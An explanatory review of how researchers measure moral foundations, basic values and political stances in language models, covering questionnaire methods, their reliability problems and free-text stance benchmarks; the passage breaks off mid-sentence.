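# Moral Values and Stances on Social Issues in Language Models

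## What moral foundations, basic values and stances are

A large language model is a computer program that learns to continue text by training on a very large body of human writing. People ask chatbots, which run on these models, about facts but also about contested matters, such as whether a country should admit more immigrants, whether God exists, or whether abortion should be legal. The writing that the models learn from is full of opinions on these questions and the moral language that goes with them. Psychologists spent decades sorting that language into categories before computer scientists applied the categories to models, so most of the vocabulary in this field comes from research on people.

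Suppose a model answers that abortion should be legal in the first months of pregnancy because no government should force a woman through a pregnancy she doesn't want, but that the fetus deserves some protection as it develops. The answer appeals to two moral concerns, freedom from coercion and protection of the vulnerable. It ranks a person's freedom to choose the course of her own life above other values, such as respect for religious custom. Its stance is that abortion should be legal, with a limit. Someone who would ban abortion can also appeal to protection of the vulnerable, with the fetus in mind. Researchers therefore can't infer an answer's stance by counting its moral words, or infer the values behind it from the stance alone.

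### Moral Foundations Theory

Much of the research on language models sorts moral concerns using Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004. *Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013) compares morality to taste. Human tongues have only a few types of taste receptor, yet cuisines differ enormously, and different moral codes might likewise develop from a few innate sensitivities. Haidt and Joseph searched accounts of virtue from many cultures for concerns that recur around the world and already had an evolutionary explanation. They chose care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (many papers write "purity"). Haidt later suggested liberty as a sixth. The example violations here paraphrase scenes that Paruzel-Czachura, Domurat and Nowak showed to women in Poland for *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life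 women* (2023).

| Foundation | Problem behind it | Example violation | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting children | A zoo trainer jabs a dolphin to make it perform | Individualizing |
| Fairness | Gaining from two-way partnerships | A boy jumps a queue because his friend works there | Individualizing |
| Loyalty | Forming coalitions that hold together | An ambassador abroad jokes about how stupid people back home are | Binding |
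| Authority | Getting on within a hierarchy | An employee runs down all the boss's ideas in public | Binding |
| Sanctity | Avoiding infectious disease | A morgue worker eats pizza off a corpse | Binding |
| Liberty | Resisting domination | A husband forbids his wife any clothes he hasn't approved | Individualizing |

Graham and colleagues rest the theory on four claims, and accept that psychologists would have to abandon it if any of them failed: evolution provides a first draft of the moral mind, culture edits that draft, quick intuitions come before reasoning, and there are several moral foundations. They aim to describe what people find wrong, without judging whether it is wrong. They also expected the list of foundations to change. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent revisions split fairness into equality and proportionality.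 A language model has no evolutionary past, so the claim about an innate first draft can't apply to it. Researchers who study models keep the theory's categories of moral concern and a hypothesis about which concerns go together.

The hypothesis divides the foundations into two groups. The individualizing foundations protect individual people, and the binding foundations tie people into groups, roles and duties. In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009) predicted that American liberals would build their morality mostly on care and fairness, while conservatives would draw on all five original foundations more evenly. In one study, 1,613 adults rated how relevant 15 considerations were to their judgments of right and wrong. The researchers left topics such as gun rights out of the wording to keep people from answering by party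 line. In the other three studies, they collected judgments of statements and scenarios, asked how much money people would want for violating a foundation, and counted words in the sermons of liberal and conservative churches. They found the predicted pattern in all four studies.

Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues (2021), in *Moral foundations and political orientation*, pooled 89 samples with 33,804 people and found the same basic difference. Effects in the much larger dataset from the website YourMorals.org looked inflated by comparison, perhaps because its visitors select themselves. The link between moral foundations and political orientation also varied in strength between countries and between Black and White respondents. "Binding" does not simply mean right-wing, since Graham and colleagues themselves point to communists, who put the group first, and to libertarians, who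 don't.

The link between moral foundations and stances on abortion depends on how researchers measure the foundations. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues surveyed 332 pro-choice and 147 pro-life women in 2021, just after Poland tightened its abortion law. When the women rated abstract principles, the pro-life group scored much higher on sanctity (4.17 against 3.12 on a six-point scale), somewhat higher on loyalty and authority, and almost the same on care. The differences disappeared once the researchers controlled for religious practice and political views. When the same women judged concrete scenes, the pro-choice group condemned violations of care and liberty slightly more harshly, and the groups differed on sanctity only after the researchers added the controls. The study used a single online sample that grew by word of mouth during street protests, so the results may not generalize well.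 Still, two measures gave different moral profiles for the same women, so we shouldn't expect every test to find the same profile in a model.

### The rival view: perceived harm

In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Schein and Gray (2018) argue that all moral judgment revolves around a template in which an agent with intentions damages a vulnerable victim, along with a broken norm and a negative feeling. In their example, readers learn that a man intentionally "gished" a little girl, who cried. Readers judge at once that he did wrong, though "gished" is a made-up word, and Schein and Gray infer that they are responding to the template.

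Harm here means perceived harm. It can be physical, mental or spiritual, and the victim can be a child, an animal or an immortal soul. On this account, conservatives who condemn unchaste behaviour do so because they see harm in it that liberals don't. The foundations are then labels for kinds of values, as genres are labels for kinds of music, and don't correspond to separate mechanisms in the mind. Gray and Pratt (2024), in *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics*, extend the argument to cultures. They argue that intention, causation and suffering are universal ingredients of morality, but that what people perceive as harm depends on where they live.

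For abortion, this means both camps are protecting a victim but disagree about who the victim is. Womick, Kubin and colleagues report twelve studies of this kind of disagreement in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*. People's assumptions about who is especially vulnerable accounted for the link between ideology and moral judgment, usually better than moral foundations did.

The dispute is about acts that seem to hurt no one, such as consensual incest. Haidt argues that people condemn these acts by intuition and then come up with a harm to justify themselves. Schein and Gray reply that only the researchers consider such acts harmless, and that participants see plenty of harm in them. If sanctity were an independent source of condemnation, disgust should make people condemn more. *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm* cites a meta-analysis in which unrelated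 disgust, from a bad smell for example, did not have this effect, which tends to support Schein and Gray. A weakness of the harm account is that once harm includes spiritual defilement, it is hard to think of a moral judgment that would refute the theory.

Yu and colleagues apply this dispute to models by asking whether they represent the foundations as separate dimensions or as a single dimension of harm. Schein and Gray could accept separate dimensions, since moral concerns could differ from one another, as musical genres do, and still all be about harm.

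### Schwartz's circle of values

Basic values are broader than moral foundations, which concern right and wrong. Values are goals that guide what people choose and how they judge, and some, like pleasure, have little to do with morality. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed in 1992 that ten basic values recur across cultures. According to Graham and colleagues, Schwartz measured a wide variety of possible values and reduced them statistically to a small core, whereas Haidt and Joseph drew the foundations from anthropology and evolutionary theory.

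The ten values form a circle, and their order matters. In order, they are self-direction (thinking and choosing for oneself), stimulation (novelty and excitement), hedonism (pleasure), achievement (success by the standards of one's society), power (status and control over people and resources), security (safety and stability), conformity (restraint to avoid upsetting others or violating their expectations), tradition (respect for custom and religion), benevolence (the welfare of people close to oneself) and universalism (the welfare of everyone, and of nature), which is next to self-direction. Conformity and tradition share one slice of the circle because both involve deferring to outside expectations.

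Neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle serve similar motives, so people who prize one tend to prize the other, while values on opposite sides conflict. For example, pursuing power interferes with equal concern for everyone, and seeking novelty conflicts with following custom. Schwartz calls these two oppositions self-enhancement versus self-transcendence and openness to change versus conservation. A later refinement divides the same circle into 19 narrower values.

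Most people endorse all ten values to some degree but prioritise them differently. We therefore learn very little about a model's priorities if its answers treat every value as important. The abortion question is useful because answering it requires ranking the values. Self-direction favours leaving the decision to the woman, while tradition and conformity, which are on the opposite side of the circle of values, count against this in communities whose religion forbids abortion.

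Two other schemes appear in this literature. The Inglehart–Welzel map places countries on two axes computed from the World Values Survey, one from traditional to secular-rational values and one from survival to self-expression. Morality-as-cooperation, a theory by the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues, derives moral rules such as helping kin, returning favours and respecting property from seven recurrent problems of cooperation.

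### How a language model works and learns

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. To write an answer, the software randomly draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same question can therefore get a different answer each time, so a single answer is weak evidence about a model.

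A language model turns incoming text into probabilities through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for every token, called an activation, and passes on an updated list. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta that anyone can download, has 32 layers, and each activation consists of 4,096 numbers. Yu and colleagues record the activation at the last token of a text, the only position where the model has taken in the whole text. One can treat an activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and ask whether texts about loyalty land in a different region from texts about care.

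Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, a model learns only to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The result is a base model, which continues text and has no particular habit of answering questions. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), which traces how stances shift during training, adds "Response:" after each question to make base models more likely to reply.

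In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect instructions with good responses and train the model to make those responses more probable. The task is still next-token prediction, but on a much smaller, more deliberately chosen set of texts.

Preference optimization usually follows. Its data consist of prompts, each with a response that annotators preferred and one that they rejected. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), developers first train a separate reward model to score responses as the annotators would. They then train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model and minimizes, on average over the data,

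$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under a frozen reference copy, $\beta$ a constant, and $\sigma$ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The quantity falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. It depends only on the contrast between the two responses, so training on two responses that take the same stance on abortion does little to change the model's stance. Simple preference optimization (SimPO) also drops the frozen copy. It compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses and requires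 the preferred response's average to be higher by a set margin.

Some models in this literature only classify the moral content of text and have no opinions to measure. For *MoralBERT*, Preniqi, Ghinassi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models on posts from Twitter, Reddit and Facebook that human annotators had labelled by moral foundation. Each model outputs only whether one virtue or vice, such as care or betrayal, is present. Such a model might label a post that calls abortion murder as "harm", but that label is not a position on abortion. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) organizes the field around this difference, separating models that researchers train on moral data from studies of the morality in models' own responses.

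OpenAI's GPT-4o will answer a question about abortion, but Bhatia and colleagues use it only to classify what other models wrote. A model's ability to recognize a value in text is not evidence that it endorses that value. Similarly, an activation pattern that appears whenever a text concerns loyalty may reflect only the subject of the text, not what the model would defend.

### Stances and stance distributions

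A stance is the position a text expresses on a stated issue, which can be support, opposition or neutrality. The issue has to be stated carefully because answering "yes" to a question can mean opposition. For example, Bhatia and colleagues ask in one question whether "we" should "close the gates and stop immigration", so a model that answers "yes" is opposing immigration.

To allow for the randomness of sampling, they generate five answers to each question. GPT-4o then assigns every answer a probability for each of the three labels, and they average the results. With invented scores for five answers to the question whether abortion should be legal, the calculation looks like this:

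| Answer | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| **Average** | **0.39** | **0.54** | **0.07** |

The bottom row is the stance distribution for this question. Averaging again over many questions on the same topic gives the distribution for the topic, which Bhatia and colleagues write as

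$$v_\theta(T) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\,\big[\,p(s \mid x, y, T)\,\big],$$

where $T$ is the topic, $x$ a question on it, $y$ an answer from the model $\theta$, and $s$ one of the three stances. They call this vector the model's "value" on the topic, on the reasoning that stances are the visible sign of an underlying position. That is a much narrower use of the word than Schwartz's. Self-direction bears on abortion, schooling and drug laws alike, while a vector for abortion concerns abortion only, so "stance distribution" is the safer name.

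An average also hides variation between answers. In the example, two answers plainly favour legal abortion and two barely commit themselves. A model that scored 0.39, 0.54 and 0.07 on all five answers would have the same average distribution. Its users would all get much the same hedged reply, whereas users of the model in the table might by chance get either clear support for legal abortion or a noncommittal answer.

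## Measuring values with questionnaires

Psychologists and pollsters have spent decades writing questionnaires about values. A chatbot can complete one in seconds, and answers from thousands of people are already available for comparison, so most early studies of values in language models gave the models a questionnaire written for people. Much of the later research is about whether the resulting scores mean anything.

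### From an item to a score

An item is a single question or statement with a fixed set of answers. In one item from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), for example, respondents rate how relevant "whether or not someone suffered emotionally" is to right and wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). To give a model this item, a researcher writes a prompt that explains the scale, states the item and usually tells the model to reply with only a number.

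The simplest score is the number that the model picks. Because sampling is random, careful researchers ask many times and take the most frequent answer. Researchers who can read off the model's probabilities for the next token have another option, the expected rating:

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \frac{\sum_{k=0}^{5} k\,p(k)}{\sum_{k=0}^{5} p(k)}$$

Here $p(k)$ is the probability that the next token is the digit $k$. Suppose a model gives the item about emotional suffering these invented probabilities:

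| Rating $k$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Any other token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p(k)$ | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| $k \times p(k)$ | 0 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.52 | 1.10 | – |

The bottom row adds up to 3.35 and the six digits have a total probability of 0.90, so the expected rating is 3.35 / 0.90, or about 3.72. The most frequent answer is 4. If further training moved 0.05 of probability from 4 to 5, the expected rating would rise to 3.78 while the most frequent answer stayed at 4, so the expected rating is more sensitive to small changes.

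The expected rating can also mislead. A model that splits its probability evenly between 0 and 5 has an expected rating of 2.5, although it never answers near the middle. Dividing by 0.90 also discards the probability of every token that isn't a digit, such as the "As" that opens "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". A model that starts this way 95% of the time still gets a rating, computed from the remaining 5%.

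Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, ask the model to write out a percentage for every option. They avoid token probabilities because these are often badly calibrated. Their method also works for models whose developers hide the probabilities. But the percentages could be the model's estimate of how people answer rather than a position it takes.

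### The main instruments

After scoring the items, researchers combine them in whatever way the questionnaire prescribes.

| Instrument | Items | What the respondent does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFQ | 30 | Rates the moral relevance of considerations and agreement with statements, from 0 to 5 | An average for each of five foundations |
| MFQ-2 | 36 | Rates how well statements describe them, from 1 to 5 | An average for each of six foundations, with equality and proportionality in place of fairness |
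| Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-21) | 21 | Rates how similar a described person is to them, on six points | A score for each of Schwartz's ten values |
| World Values Survey | Hundreds | Answers an interviewer, often on a scale from 1 to 10 | Answers to compare with those of whole countries |
| Political Compass Test | 62 | Agrees or disagrees, mildly or strongly, with no neutral option | A left–right and a libertarian–authoritarian coordinate |

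MFQ-2 matters mostly in later experiments, where researchers use it to check whether changing a model's activations changes its answers.

Scoring for the Portrait Values Questionnaire corrects for respondents who rate everything highly, which plain averages do not. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) follows Schwartz's practice with people and subtracts a respondent's overall average rating from their average for each value. If a model averages 5.5 on benevolence, 4.0 on power and 5.0 overall, its centred scores are +0.5 for benevolence and −1.0 for power. These scores show the model's priorities even if it endorses every value.

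The World Values Survey has run since 1981, and its latest wave covers 66 countries and regions with more than a thousand respondents each. This makes it the obvious source for studying whose opinions a model resembles. But many of its questions make no sense for a computer program. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) dropped the questions about income, health and personal experience and replaced phrases like "your life" with "human life" so that models would refuse less often. The rewording turns a question about what the respondent values into one about what is valuable in general.

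The Political Compass Test comes from a website, and critics have doubted its theoretical grounding. It still became popular in this field, perhaps because it plots a model's result as a single point on a chart.

### What the Moral Foundations Questionnaire found

In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) gave the MFQ to several versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and to Google's PaLM, all long out of date. They asked each question 50 times, starting afresh each time so that earlier answers had no influence, and took the majority answer. Then they added up the gaps between each model's five foundation scores and the average scores of various human groups.

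With no political instruction, most of the models were closest to conservatives. DaVinci2, the GPT-3 version that resembled people most, had a total gap of 1.23 from conservatives, 1.48 from moderates and 4.03 from liberals in an anonymous online sample. PaLM was closest to South Korean conservatives, but by a small margin (0.900, compared with 0.933 for South Korean moderates).

This result is strange because most other tests of language models find a lean to the left. The scoring may explain part of it. Conservatives rate the moral foundations more evenly than liberals do, so a model that gives everything similar ratings will score close to conservatives whatever its views on abortion or taxes. DaVinci2 did weight the foundations more evenly than human liberals do, though it still put fairness and care at the top and authority at the bottom. Centring wouldn't help, because it removes a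 respondent's overall rating level but doesn't change how even the ratings are.

When Abdulhai and colleagues told DaVinci2 that it was politically conservative, its scores were further from those of real conservatives than its default scores were, because it rated fairness lower, and conservatives also rate fairness highly. They suggest that the model had learned a caricature of conservatives from its training data. *Political Bias in LLMs* describes a similar pattern in openly available models that answered the MFQ with political personas. The models' answers varied a lot between repetitions and correlated only weakly with human data, and the conservative personas matched real conservatives particularly badly.

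*Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models* (Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues, 2025) compares human data with a model's answers under three conditions: no role, an explicit ideology, and a constructed persona with demographic traits. The conditions are kept separate because a model could imitate conservatives well or badly regardless of its default answers. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) adds that studies of this kind show that moral and political answers are associated, but not whether a model's moral priorities cause its political ones.

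Abdulhai and colleagues tested whether MFQ scores relate to a model's behaviour by asking DaVinci2 to donate to the charity Save the Children. They offered it five amounts from $10 to $250 and calculated the average donation by weighting each amount by its probability. A prompt that raised the model's loyalty score produced an average donation of $144.87, and one that raised its care score produced $88.09. They conclude that MFQ scores correspond to behaviour on other tasks.

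The donation results are weak evidence that a model's questionnaire score predicts its behaviour, because the prompts changed both the questionnaire answers and the donations. A model's unprompted score might still predict nothing about its unprompted behaviour. The results are also hard to reconcile with each other. Conservatives put more weight on loyalty than liberals do, yet telling the model that it was conservative cut the average donation to $23.93, mostly because it declined to give anything in seven of ten runs.

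A model's training data may also include the questionnaire itself. The MFQ and discussions of it are widely available online, and Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-3 may have trained on filled-in copies. *Comparing Moral Values in Western English-speaking societies and LLMs with Word Associations* avoids direct questions for this reason. It builds a network from a model's word associations and spreads moral ratings through it.

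### Forcing a choice

A questionnaire only works if the respondent picks one of the answers. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reviewed twelve earlier papers that gave the Political Compass Test to language models and found that ten used prompts meant to make the model choose, which researchers call a forced choice. They then tested ten models of the time without forcing a choice.

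Röttger and colleagues showed each model all 62 propositions with the four options, without telling it to pick one. Three of the four GPT models they tested never gave a valid answer. The most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, gave a valid answer about three quarters of the time. They read 100 of the invalid answers and found that in 95 the model stressed that it could not hold an opinion. In 63 the model argued both sides, and in 22 it argued for one side. Only 6 were plain refusals. Many of the invalid answers were therefore substantive replies that did not fit any of the four options.

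The researchers then tried four prompts meant to force a choice. The mildest told the model to answer only with the label, and the most extreme added that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-4 gave few or no valid answers under any of the prompts. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped complying when the prompts included threats, while one Mistral model complied every time. So a study that reports compass positions for several models may have put quite different amounts of pressure on each.

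Small changes in wording also affected the answers. Röttger and colleagues wrote ten versions of the opening question, using words such as "view", "opinion" and "thoughts". GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". Its answers switched between agreement and disagreement on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral's did on 14. On the chart, the paraphrases moved GPT-3.5 from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4), further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own 2020 chart. Both models still stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under all ten wordings.

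Those models are old, so the problem might be limited to them. Two audits from 2026 examine the measurement more systematically, though mostly with small models.

### Audits of the survey method

Libovický gave 143 World Values Survey questions to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), in English, German and Czech. He varied whether the model answered with only a number or reasoned step by step first, and whether the software sampled tokens at random or always took the most probable one (greedy decoding). Many papers barely mention these two choices. To compare a model with a country, he rescaled all answers to run from 0 to 1, squared the difference between the model's and the country's average answers on each question, and averaged the squares over all questions.

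With step-by-step reasoning and sampling, Mistral's answers were 0.022 away from those of the United States, about as far as Western countries are from each other. With the same reasoning and greedy decoding, they were 0.188 away. The largest distance between any two countries in the comparison, Germany and Iran, was 0.069. Taking square roots gives a typical gap on a ten-point scale of about 1.3 points with sampling and 3.9 with greedy decoding. Changing only the decoding method therefore made the same model's answers look either similar to Americans' or unlike those of any country. Averages needed about 100 samples to stabilize, and most of the earlier studies that Libovický lists used between one and ten.

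Matching people's average answers isn't enough, because their opinions are also correlated. For example, someone who wants a larger role for religion is more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický computed the correlation between every pair of questions, across respondents for people and across repeated runs for models, and measured the distance between the two sets of correlations. The distance between any two countries was between 0.64 and 0.95. Mistral in its best setup was 1.62 away from the United States. Across all setups, the models were 1.1 to 2.1 away from the human data, and their answers were more strongly correlated than people's.

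Each run was a single conversation, so the model could see its earlier answers and may have tried to stay consistent with them. People also answer in one interview, but they can't reread the transcript. Even without this difference, treating a run as equivalent to a person would be an assumption.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, examined where models land on the Inglehart–Welzel map when they answer the ten survey questions behind it. They tested twelve models, nine of them with 8 billion parameters or fewer. For each model $m$ and question $q$ they computed a noise-to-signal ratio:

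$$\text{NSR}(m,q) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q) + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$$

The first term is the standard deviation of the model's answers over ten repeats of the same prompt. The second is the standard deviation over 30 versions of the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a question), which differed in tone and in how they described the respondent. The denominator is the spread of the models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means the noise within one model is larger than the typical difference between models.

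In 49 of 117 usable cases (42%), the ratio exceeded 1. Ratios were highest for the question of whether abortion is justifiable, with a median of 1.38 and a maximum of 5.56. Changing only the tone of the system prompt moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between countries. Larger models weren't reliably more stable. GPT-4o had a ratio above 1 on six of the ten questions, compared with two for the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

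The 42% depends on how the noise is calculated and which models are in the study. Nguyen and Ahmad add the two standard deviations, which gives the largest possible noise. If both are 0.6 and the denominator is 1, their ratio is 1.2, whereas the usual formula for independent sources of noise, the square root of the summed squares, gives 0.85. With that formula, some of the 49 cases would presumably drop below the threshold. The denominator also depends on the models chosen. If all twelve gave nearly the same answer to a question, even a very steady model could exceed the threshold. The ratio therefore measures whether the survey can distinguish these models, not whether any one model has a settled answer.

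When asked how justifiable homosexuality is, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 25 of 29 reworded prompts differently from the reference prompt. The standard deviation was only 1.23 on a ten-point scale, so most of the changes must have been small.

Refusals are harder to correct for. Llama-3.1-8B declined to answer the questions on abortion and homosexuality under all 30 prompts, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic speakers, declined the one on national pride, so neither model was placed on the map. These questions are among those that best distinguish countries, so leaving them out makes the map much less useful. Rewording a question to get around a refusal can add noise. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT had refused the original question on God's importance, that item became the noisiest of the ten. Restoring the original wording lowered its median ratio from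 1.45 to 0.95.

### Better items, rankings and coherence tests

Some researchers have responded by building better instruments. Han and colleagues object that questionnaire items are abstract and unlike what users ask. They took 104 real queries from chatbot logs, a Reddit forum and an advice column, and had GPT-4o write five different responses to each. About 46 people then rated each of the 520 responses on a six-point scale for how similar it was to their own thoughts, and also filled in the PVQ-21. If people who value tradition tend to identify with a response, it becomes an item for tradition. A model rates the same responses on the same scale.

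With this procedure, nobody has to guess which value a text expresses. Such guesses are unreliable. When Han and colleagues checked samples from two existing datasets in the same way, they confirmed only 5% of the value labels in one and 10% in the other. Across 44 models, benevolence, security and self-direction scored high, while tradition, power and achievement scored low.

The questionnaire items may be less valid than they look. Han and colleagues kept a response for a value if the correlation was at least 0.3 in size and statistically significant, and 549 of the 5,200 possible pairs passed. With 46 raters, roughly 200 pairs would pass by chance alone. When they instructed GPT-4o to prioritise benevolence, its benevolence score rose by 0.11 and its security score by 1.08. They take this to mean that GPT-4o understands benevolence poorly, but it could equally mean that the benevolence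 items, which were validated on people, don't measure benevolence in a model.

*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a Q-sort, which forces respondents to make trade-offs. They place statements in columns from lowest to highest priority, and each column holds a fixed number. The study used 140 moral statements and nine columns, with only eight places in the top column, so no respondent could give every statement high priority. Thirty-five people sorted the statements by hand. Twelve models ranked all 140 statements ten times at each of two randomness settings, and a program divided the rankings into columns.

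The people fell into three broad viewpoints, which Zheng and colleagues call empathic protection, civic decency, and liberty and accountability. The models' average rankings correlated only weakly with even the closest of these viewpoints, with a median of 0.14 and a maximum of 0.33. How consistently a model ranked the statements had little to do with how closely it matched a human viewpoint. Two Qwen models produced nearly the same order every time, while GPT-5.1's rankings correlated at only about 0.47 with one another. Even perfect consistency doesn't prove that a model has settled priorities, because a model that copied out the statements in a fixed order would also achieve it.

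Zheng and colleagues' main measure compares people and models on which statements rise and fall together in their rankings. Among people, these patterns come from differences between viewpoints, but a model's come from differences between its own repeated runs, and a model whose runs don't differ gets no score. It is hard to see why random variation within one model should be organised like disagreement among people, so low scores on this measure don't tell us much. Ranking also didn't solve the wording problem. When Zheng and colleagues paraphrased the prompt for GPT-5.1, its average rankings under the two wordings correlated at 0.10 at the lowest randomness setting and 0.30 at the higher one.

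Economists have long had to judge survey answers that nobody can check, such as how much a cleaner river is worth to a household. They do this by testing whether answers change when they should. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) applies this method to language models. Alexander and Kling asked six models to advise a household on voting for a water-quality policy at different tax levels. Support should fall as the tax rises. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended voting yes in all 600 first-round votes, even when the tax was $3,000 a year for a household earning $75,000. The newer Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra almost never recommended voting yes at that tax level, and they passed every test of this kind that Alexander and Kling could score.

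Haiku's failure depended on the question format. In an earlier round, Alexander and Kling asked for the highest acceptable tax instead of a vote, and Haiku's typical answers were between $575 and $1,650. A questionnaire with only yes-or-no questions would have recorded a very firm commitment to clean water that Haiku's answers in the other format don't support.

The same idea would apply to moral questions. A model's answers on abortion should probably depend on the stage of pregnancy or a danger to the woman's life, but they shouldn't depend on whether the prompt says "view" or "opinion". Passing such a test shows that answers are coherent, not that they are right or even typical of people. The values implied by the two newest models' votes, for example, were about four and six times the human averages.

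### What a score can support

In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) defend the Political Compass Test on different grounds, citing work by David Rozado in which models leaned in the same direction across many political tests. They infer that the compass measures something broader than its own 62 propositions. In their own experiments, seven open models played 200,000 different personas, and their answers fell mostly in the left-libertarian quarter. Reordering the answer options moved the centre of Llama-3.1-70B's answers by less than 0.1 on the compass, and rewording the prompt moved it by about 0.7.

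This is a good argument that the tests capture the direction of a model's lean. It also fits the critics' data, since Röttger and colleagues' two models always scored in the left-libertarian quarter, and all ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place fell in the half of the map that stresses self-expression. Random noise would have scattered them. But the argument doesn't show that the exact coordinates are reliable, and agreement between political tests is weaker evidence when the tests share a format and cover similar topics. On the MFQ, which covers different topics, GPT-3 scored close to conservatives.

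Questionnaires can support a claim such as "this model gives left-libertarian answers when it has to choose among four options" well. It is also reasonable to use them to compare two versions of a model if the prompts and settings are identical, there are many samples, and the difference is larger than what paraphrasing produces. It is not reasonable to conclude from one prompt that a model is more Swedish than German.

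Surveys of people assume that answers reflect how respondents behave, but Libovický points out that nothing guarantees this for a language model. Röttger and colleagues tested a small part of this assumption by asking GPT-3.5 and Mistral to write blog posts and opinion pieces that took a clear stance on the same 62 propositions. On 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed in its own prose. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any proposition, which suggests that the multiple-choice format itself encouraged agreement. About two thirds of the changes on economic propositions were from left to right, so someone relying on the questionnaire would have expected these models to write more left-wing articles than they did.

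## Measuring stances in free text

People usually ask chatbots for essays, speeches or social media posts rather than ratings from 1 to 5, so researchers also need to measure stances in free text. They choose issues, write prompts that resemble real requests and collect many answers. A second language model, called an LLM judge, classifies the stance of each answer. The researchers compare some of its labels with human labels and combine the judge's labels into a score. Choices made at each step can change the result.

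### Building realistic prompts

The most thorough attempt to measure stances in free text is *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started from 1.77 million opening messages that people had sent to chatbots. They kept the English ones, dropped irrelevant requests such as coding questions, and used GPT-4 to pick out about 32,000 that concerned political matters. A program grouped similar messages into 396 clusters. The researchers then removed spam, very toxic clusters and clusters that weren't about an issue, which left 212 issues, from capitalism to the Yugoslav Wars.

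Each issue has three framings: neutral ("capitalism"), positive ("capitalism being good") and negative ("capitalism being bad"). The writing tasks come from the same messages. Annotators turned them into templates by replacing the issue with a blank and deleting words that favoured a side, but kept everything else, including typing errors. For example, one user's request for a positive "poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment became a template for a "poeem" about any issue. Combining 212 issues, three framings and 3,916 templates gives 2,490,576 prompts. For the experiments, Röttger and colleagues used 1,000 of the templates and had each model answer every resulting prompt five times, for over three million answers per model.

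Real messages make better prompts than invented ones, but the ones collected aren't a representative sample, because many came from people who used free research websites or shared their conversations through a browser plugin. AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, an older blog post, points out that outside researchers can't see what most users ask. Combining every issue with every template also produces requests that hardly anyone would make, such as a chaotic rap about the Holocaust, and these count as much as a request for a short essay on immigration.

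The wording of an issue can also affect the stance a model appears to take. IssueBench includes "the ethics of abortion" and "the reduction of carbon emissions". The first phrase names a debate, so it is hard to be for or against it, while the second names a goal that one can support. A model that writes balanced essays about abortion and favourable ones about cutting emissions may be responding partly to this difference in phrasing.

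### Judging the answers

The judge in IssueBench sorts answers into six categories: only pro, mostly pro, neutral or ambivalent, mostly con, only con, and refusal. "Mostly" means that the text overwhelmingly favours one side but briefly mentions the other. To check the judge, two of the researchers labelled 500 answers by hand. They disagreed on 14, and a third researcher settled those.

They then tried 13 language models as judges, with eight different prompts each, and scored them by macro F1. For one category, F1 is

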